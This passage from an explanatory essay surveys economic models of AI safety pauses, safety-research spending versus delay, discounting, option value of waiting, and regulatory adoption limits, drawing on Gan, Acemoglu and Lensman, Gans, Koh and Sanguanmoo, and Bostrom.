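
The same year of delay can therefore leave a risk of 76 percent or 9 percent. The figure in the third row is well below 75 percent because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns something from studying the models it already runs. If that assumption is wrong, a pause devoted to serving customers achieves much less.

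A pause can sometimes help even if researchers learn nothing during it. The supply of computing power keeps growing, so a company that resumes at full strength passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it otherwise would. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points if the pause comes at the start. The benefit depends on his assumption that developing twice as fast doesn't make each advance more dangerous. By contrast, if safety research achieves nothing, steadily slowing capability research enough to finish a year late raises the chance of catastrophe by more than five points, and restricting research to old models raises it by almost seventeen.

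### Safety research first, then the normal path

Gan's main policy puts all the safety-only research at the beginning. The company stops development for a year and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, reaching every milestone a year late.

As computing power grows, the second stage needs a smaller share of it. If the supply doubles every six months, it quadruples during the year. Capability research normally takes half the supply, so an eighth of the larger supply is enough to match the original pace. In the most protective version, the other seven-eighths goes to safety and none goes to customers until development ends in month 30.

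Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the company to keep two promises: the total hazard stays below 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and no milestone arrives more than a year late. Under the policy, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in his main scenario. Below 0.57 times, no policy would allow it to keep both.

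With safety research at its minimum productivity, 0.69 times normal, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At the same productivity, full speed would carry a risk of about 88 percent, compared with 75 percent in the main scenario, which assumes normal productivity.

These numbers come from a worked example. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example" and estimated that regulation could lower the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan derives the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause would achieve that reduction. He notes that other forecasts are much lower, including the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100.

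The policy imposes a large loss on customers, which Gan measures by the value of the services they receive. That value rises with the quality of the models and with the square root of the computing power that serves them. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it over two. The percentage is smaller over a longer period because the loss ends in month 30 and the total includes more services received after that.

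| Period considered | Services lost, most protective policy |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 100% |
| 3 years | 62% |
| 5 years | 13% |

A short horizon makes safety look very costly, while ordinary discounting has almost no effect. Once development ends, growing computing power raises the yearly value of services so fast that a planner would have to discount at about 69 percent a year to offset the growth, far above the 3 percent Gan uses. An official who ignores everything after the next two years therefore has a much stronger objection to the policy than a planner who discounts later years.

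The five-year loss of services also depends heavily on how long development takes. If the full-speed path lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would get nothing until month 48, and the policy would reduce five-year services by 43 percent.

Gan reports services and risk separately, without combining them in one measure of welfare, and his service losses assume that customers survive to use the services. Suppose instead that a catastrophe ends all services, still leaving out the value of life itself. At normal productivity, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers can expect 85 percent of the five-year services they would receive at full speed without a catastrophe. If the company develops at full speed, they can expect only 27 percent. Over two years, however, they can expect almost half at full speed and nothing under the policy. An official who considers only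 those two years would therefore reject the policy, even though it triples expected services over five years.

### Buying safety without delay

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares this with taking computing power from capability research, which causes delay. Both options reduce the services customers receive, so he can measure them in the same unit.

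The table compares several policies at normal productivity. The third row applies Gan's formula to the extreme case in which customers give up everything during the dangerous period and capability research continues at its usual pace. The fourth row shows the cheapest learn-first policy that keeps both of Gan's promises.

| Policy | Delay | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
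| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Customers fund some extra safety research, most of it early | None | 0.4% | 51% |
| Customers give up all computing power for 18 months | None | 3.2% | 29% |
| Safety first, cheapest version | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| Safety first, most protective version | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

Safety spending without delay achieves the first reductions in risk with the smallest loss of services to customers. Giving up 0.4 percent of five-year services cuts the risk by almost a third. Gan finds that also slowing capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss. But safety spending alone cannot bring the risk below about 29 percent in this scenario, because by then it has taken all of the customers' computing power. A delay of seven and a half months lowers the risk to 8 percent with a slightly larger loss of services.

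The figures for delay assume that customers receive their usual 45 percent of computing power once development ends. If they could also use the half previously used for capability research, each month of delay would postpone a larger gain, and the loss in the fourth row would rise from 4.1 to about 6.5 percent of the same five-year total.

The answer to this question also determines whether computing power for a little more safety research beyond the second row should come from customers or from capability research. If customers can use all the freed computing power, taking more from them removes 35 percent more hazard than taking it from capability research, for the same loss of services. If they can use none of it, capability research is the better source. In Gan's main scenario, the two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent of computing power.

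The result also depends on how the company uses its computing power today. Gan assumes that half goes to capability research. If the share is above 64 percent, taking computing power from research involves a smaller loss than taking it from elsewhere, even when customers could use all the computing power freed, because a small cut to a large research programme causes little delay. According to Gan, the AI company Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour some delay.

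### When spending beats delay

Spending runs into diminishing returns sooner than time does. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only a fifth. To end up with as much safety knowledge as a one-year pause would add at the usual rate, a company that does not pause must devote 27 percent of its computing power to safety throughout the 18 months. To match a two-year pause, it needs 67 percent, which is more than is available because capability research uses half.

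Spending more on safety has an advantage over pausing when the present danger is already high. A pause extends the time spent running the current model, while moving computing power from customers to safety research does not extend the time spent at any dangerous level. Suppose the current hazard is 5 percent a month and the cumulative hazard still ahead is 0.5. A pause then lowers the risk only if safety research removes at least about 10 percent of later hazard each month. Extra spending without a pause lowers the risk if the research removes any later hazard at all, though the reduction may not be worth the cost.

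Safety work may speed up AI development. The AI Futures Project says most research will probably mix safety and capability work, and assumes in its calculations that a 25 percent share for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly. It proposes making companies publish their safety work, so that they share any capability gains with competitors. Without such a rule, a company could relabel its ordinary research as safety spending, and a limit on capability research would protect people better than a safety budget.

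Early spending also achieves less if the most useful research needs AI systems that do not exist yet. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AIs to help with safety research, which makes time late in development more valuable. Methods that work on today's models may also fail on later ones. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if early knowledge keeps its full value. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of development, the reduction is 44 points. In that case, a planner may do better to save some of the budget for later or to pause at a later stage.

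### How the reason for discounting affects the choice

A planner's reason for favouring the present affects the choice between safety spending and delay, as well as the size of the safety budget, because delay is a far greater loss for some planners than for others. The table compares the cost of postponing a safe and beneficial technology by one year with the cost of paying for safety. It measures both in years of present consumption per person and excludes any reduction in risk from either.

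| Cost to the planner | Years of present consumption |
|---|---|
| Spending 10% of GDP on safety for ten years | 1.1 |
| One-year delay, consumption would rise 57%, γ = 2 | 0.4 |
| One-year delay, consumption would become unlimited, γ = 2 | 1.0 |
| One-year delay, people now alive would live 1,400 years, ρ = 3% | 3.6 |
| One-year delay, people now alive would live 1,400 years, ρ = 0 | 153 |

The second and third rows describe a generational planner whose population and lifespans stay the same. With utility as sharply curved as γ = 2, even unlimited consumption adds only the equivalent of one year's present consumption each year, so a short delay means giving up no more than a large safety budget would. If delay also allows useful safety research, the planner has good reason both to delay and to spend on safety.

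The last two rows count only people now alive and use Bostrom's assumptions about life extension, with no change in quality of life. In each year of delay, 2.5 percent of them die before the new medicine arrives. Without discounting, people lose an average of 35 years of life each in exchange for one more year before the launch. Someone who accepts these assumptions should spend very heavily on safety before agreeing to wait another year. A discount rate of 3 percent removes almost all of the difference.

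Impatience can also make delay more attractive than safety spending, because the losses from delay come later. Suppose a new technology is ten years away. Safety spending starts now, but postponing the launch by a year loses nothing until the original launch date. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a planner counts that later loss at only about two-thirds of its size. Someone reluctant to pay for safety today may therefore readily agree to a future delay, even though the delay will achieve little unless somebody pays for research in the meantime.

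## Waiting in order to learn

Safety research can make a technology less dangerous. By waiting, people can also learn how dangerous the technology was all along, which matters most if nobody can undo its use. A planner who launches now gives up the chance to act on what people learn next year. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open option value.

### A year's wait for a test

Suppose a new technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Launching it adds 100 units of welfare if it is safe and loses 100 units if it is dangerous, and the launch is irreversible. The expected value of launching today is therefore 90 − 10 = 80 units.

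In a year, researchers will have a test that fails half of all dangerous technologies and 2 percent of safe ones. A technology that fails has a 74 percent chance of being dangerous, so the planner never launches it. The planner does launch one that passes, since its chance of being dangerous is about 5 percent. On average, the test prevents losses of 5 units and its false alarms reduce gains by 1.8, so waiting is worth 83.2 units before discounting.

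| Discount rate ρ | Launch now | Wait a year for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 83.2 |
| 1% a year | 80 | 82.4 |
| 5% a year | 80 | 79.1 |

The planner waits when the discount rate ρ is 1 percent, launches at once when it is 5 percent, and finds the two options equally good at 3.9 percent. If only people now alive count, their death rate of 2.5 percent a year adds to the discount rate, and waiting becomes a mistake at a ρ of only 1.4 percent.

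A test has no value unless its result could change the decision. If a dangerous launch caused a loss of only 20 units, the planner would launch even after a failed test, so there would be no reason to wait for the test. Discounting can have the same effect when the harm comes late. Suppose the loss of 100 units occurs thirty years after the launch. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it counts as 74 units, and the test is still worth waiting for. At 5 percent, it counts as 22, and the planner would launch whatever the result.

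### Slow adoption while society watches for harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Sectors using it when the disaster occurs may be unable to switch back, and if they can't, they suffer damage in every later year. The damage is proportional to the technology's output, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

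Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Let μ be the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur, η the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and d the damage as a multiple of N. If the two technologies start out equally productive, the planner should switch the sector when

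N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain in output. The right side is the chance of getting stuck this year, multiplied by the discounted loss from being stuck.

Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. With λ at 5 percent a year, μ falls to 8 percent after twenty years and 3 percent after forty. Sectors where misuse would do little damage adopt the technology first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage misuse would do. If they were all alike, they would wait and then adopt it at the same time.

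In their numerical example, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, damage ranges from one to five times output, and ρ is 4 percent. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. The first is that the damage grows along with the technology. The second is that when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little. By the paper's formula, the first sectors still adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, in year 9 rather than year 18. It falls behind only after about year 22, and by year 40 it has reached 30 percent of sectors, compared with 78 percent for the slower-growing one.

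The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. The next table gives the result at other rates, assuming no disaster occurs.

| Discount rate ρ | Full adoption if the technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 61 years | no solution |
| 4% a year | 43 years | 59 years |
| 5% a year | 36 years | 32 years |
| 6% a year | 31 years | 24 years |

A higher discount rate speeds up adoption, and at 5 percent it is again best to adopt the faster technology sooner. Permanent damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year has a present value of 500 times its first year's amount at a discount rate of 4 percent, but only 83 times at 5 percent. A small change in the discount rate can therefore remove the paradox. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it also disappears, at any discount rate the model allows, in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's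 output.

The model cannot represent a very patient planner, because the discount rate ρ must exceed the growth rate or the value of the future becomes infinite. This restriction follows from the assumption that extra output never loses value as people get richer (γ = 0). Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 percent to match a risk-free interest rate, so it is closer to a consumption discount rate than to an ethical judgement about later generations. They acknowledge that a different attitude to risk could change the results substantially.

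Private firms would adopt too quickly if they bore only part of the damage. In an example where a firm's own loss is the square root of the social damage, full adoption comes after about 30 years instead of 43 in one case, and 40 instead of 59 in the other. A government could tax early use, or bar the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the danger looks small. Acemoglu and Lensman call the second option a regulatory sandbox.

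### When people learn only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. Under learning by doing, a ban protects people from harm but also prevents them from learning whether the technology is harmful.

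In his model, full use brings a benefit b in each of two periods. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If a share x of the economy uses the technology in the first period, the planner discovers the damage with probability x. Suppose first that people can stop using the technology. Let w be the weight of the second period relative to the first. The planner should then adopt everywhere at once if

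μ < (1 + w)b/(d + wb).

(Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus.)

If the damage is four times the benefit, a planner who cannot learn anything adopts only if μ is below 25 percent. With two one-year periods and a 5 percent discount rate, the chance to learn raises this limit to 39 percent. If a one-year trial settles the question permanently, the limit rises to 97 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent and 87 percent at 5 percent, because w then covers all later years.

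Impatience therefore discourages early use here, because information comes from use and an impatient planner invests less in information by running fewer trials. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model information comes from waiting, so investing less in it means launching sooner.

When use is irreversible, the best policy lies between full use and none. The chance to learn leads optimistic planners to adopt less and some pessimistic planners to adopt more. With the same damage and a 5 percent discount rate, a planner who thinks harm is 20 percent likely should adopt the technology in about two-thirds of the economy in the first year, but would adopt it everywhere if learning were impossible. At 28 percent, a planner who could not learn would not adopt it at all, but the chance to learn justifies adoption in about 40 percent of the economy.

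The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well when conditions there resemble the real world, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as students may do when AI can write their essays. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise favours small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them.

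Gans has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind, and says his concern is not with unprecedented dangers. His argument does not carry over to extinction, because his model assumes that using a technology in a tenth of the economy does a tenth of the damage and that the planner can react afterwards. A single release of an engineered pathogen could do all of the damage and leave nobody to learn from it. Early use can still teach people about such dangers if weaker versions of the technology show the same faults on a survivable scale.

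### A limit for regulators who do not know how firms learn

A regulator may not know which kind of learning is taking place, and the firm developing the technology usually knows more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that works reasonably well however the firm learns. In their model, development is irreversible and the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, for instance because it would not bear all the harm.

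They recommend an adaptive limit. The firm may develop the technology up to the limit without any extra tax, but no further. The regulator raises the limit when its own evidence is reassuring and lowers it when that evidence is worrying. Of all possible rules, this one gives the best worst-case result.

The worst case is a firm that slowly grows more confident because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the firm would continue if the risk were below 20 percent, and the regulator only if it were below 10 percent. The firm starts with an estimate of 19 percent, which falls to 15 after some time without an accident. The firm has learned something true and continues, although a regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that it can lead a firm to fully develop a harmful technology, and that a little learning can be worse than none.

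A strict limit prevents this. Below the limit, the firm can still stop if it discovers a danger, and the regulator, being more cautious than the firm, would then want to stop too. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the rule later, so the firm cannot gain by holding back in the hope of gentler treatment.

The rule needs no assumption about what the firm learns, but it depends on the regulator's beliefs. A regulator who is badly wrong about the danger will set the wrong limit. The rule also gives up some average performance to guarantee a result in the worst case. If the regulator knew that Gans's kind of learning applied and that use was reversible, it could allow much more.

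In *Technology Speed Limits*, their later study, people learn both from developing the technology and from the passage of time, and impatience counts against waiting. A speed limit then preserves the option of stopping permanently. The study also concludes that the pause on giant AI experiments called for in a 2023 open letter would have been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by mid-2026 and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is good, but the first is the kind of evidence that produces weak optimism, since people would usually see years without a disaster even if a rare one were coming.

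### A short pause at the end

Bostrom adds that the date of a pause matters as well as its length. Before developers can build a superintelligent AI, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the AI exists but is not yet in general use, they can examine the thing itself, run it under restrictions and use its abilities to help with their work. He divides the time into five phases:

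- Phase 1, before the capability exists, when safety improves at a moderate rate.
- Phase 2a, the first weeks or months afterwards, when it improves very fast.
- Phase 2b, about a year of progress that is still fast.
- Phase 2c, several years at roughly the rate of phase 1, because the easier problems are solved.
- Phase 2d, an indefinite period of very slow progress.

His scenarios vary how fast the risk falls. Suppose, for example, that it falls at an annual rate of 10 percent in phase 1, 90 percent for the three months of phase 2a, 50 percent for the year of phase 2b, 10 percent for the five years of phase 2c and 1 percent after that. If the risk is 50 percent when the capability arrives, it falls to 28 percent after three months and 14 percent after fifteen months. Researchers would need twelve extra years to achieve the same reduction before the capability exists.

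The risk bar from Bostrom's basic model still shows when to stop waiting, but it rises whenever progress slows. For people now alive, with ρ at 3 percent and life after the launch twice as good, the bar is 5 percent in phase 2b and 25 percent in phase 2c. The risk is 14 percent when phase 2b ends, which is above the first bar but below the second, so the planner launches then. The table gives the best pause for several planners. Planners who count all generations face a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year until the launch.

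| Planner | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, ρ = 3% | 15 months | 14% |
| People now alive, ρ = 1.5% | 15 months | 14% |
| People now alive, mortality already low, ρ = 3% | 3.3 years | 11% |
| People now alive, mortality already low, ρ = 1.5% | 6.3 years | 8% |
| All generations, ρ = 2% | 5.8 years | 9% |
| All generations, ρ = 0 | 6.3 years | 8% |

In the third and fourth rows, new medicine has already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 when the pause begins. Waiting then harms people now alive mainly by delaying benefits they would rather have sooner, so the discount rate matters more. Bostrom likewise finds that lower mortality lengthens the pause only moderately at 3 percent, but can lead to long waits at 1.5 percent, especially if the risk starts very high. Expecting such medicine has a similar effect. He calculates that if people knew deaths from ageing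 would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting fifty years would be no deadlier than waiting ten is today.

He thinks mortality is more likely to rise than fall at that stage, because nearly finished AI could help people make weapons or destabilize governments, while new medicines take years to test. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pause slightly.

Planners disagree less about how long to wait when progress is front-loaded. A planner who counts all generations equally waits 38 years if progress is a steady 10 percent a year, but only 6.3 years if it is front-loaded, because by then research is so slow that the background hazard outweighs the benefit of waiting longer. But if progress in the last phase, 2d, were 2 percent a year instead of 1, this planner would wait almost three decades longer.

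When Bostrom lets the planner shorten phase 1 as well, the best policy in many scenarios is to hurry towards the capability and pause once it exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the example above with a 3 percent discount rate, an extra year of phase 1 would lower the final risk only from 14 to about 13 percent, too little to justify the deaths and the delay.

### Letting test results decide the date

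In another version, Bostrom's planner doesn't know the risk at the start of the pause, only that it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with a remaining risk of 40 percent has a 40 percent chance of failing its test, so a single result provides little information about any one system.

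Even such crude tests change the estimate considerably. Safety work lowers the average risk from 50 to 40 percent before the first test. A pass then lowers it to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. After a second round of work and a second pass, it is 13 percent, compared with 32 percent after the same work without any tests.

A planner who responds to test results can launch early after several passes and keep working after failures. A fixed launch date has to be a compromise between the two situations. The flexible rule can never do worse, because the planner could always ignore the results. Bostrom finds that testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The gains in his model are small, which he attributes partly to the tests being rare and not very sensitive.

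All of the gain from waiting depends on the planner's willingness to act on a bad result. In the two-date example, a planner who waits a year at a 1 percent discount rate and then launches regardless of the test result gets 79.2 units, less than the 80 from launching immediately. Gans's condition for laboratories also applies to a test during the pause, which is informative only if the AI behaves in the test as it will in general use.

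### If the late pause never happens

The models favour different policies mainly because they differ on where information comes from and whether people can undo their mistakes.

| Model | Favours early use if | Favours waiting if |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Damage is small, or sectors can switch back | Damage is large and lasting, and time alone reveals it |
| Gans | Only use reveals harm, and people can stop | Use is irreversible and the planner would otherwise adopt everywhere |
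| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The technology is still below the regulator's limit | It has reached the limit, whatever the firm believes |
| Bostrom | The risk is already low, or waiting hardly lowers it | The capability exists and safety is improving fast |

Bostrom's advice to hurry now is dangerous because it makes sense only if somebody can stop later. By then the AI may be worth a great deal of money to its developer, and competitors may be close behind. He considers a pause by the leading company the most attractive kind, since it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

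A pause of a few months could still help a great deal. In the example, a six-month pause lowers the risk from 50 to 24 percent, almost three-quarters of the reduction that fifteen months would achieve. A longer pause would probably need government involvement. Bostrom worries that a government ban might exempt the military, drive work into secret programmes or become permanent. A pause that comes too early could also seem pointless afterwards and leave people less willing to pause when it matters.

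Gan raises the further problem that a late pause cannot undo risks people have already faced. If weaker systems are themselves hazardous, a company may exceed an acceptable monthly risk well before the final stage. Bostrom's model leaves this out because its AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch.

The chance that a late pause will happen therefore affects what to do now. The planner with a 3 percent discount rate expects a risk of 14 percent after a fifteen-month pause and 50 percent without one. Slowing down beforehand is a mistake if the pause is certain, but if the chance of a pause is below about 70 percent, the planner should slow down in phase 1 as well, even though safety research is much less productive then.
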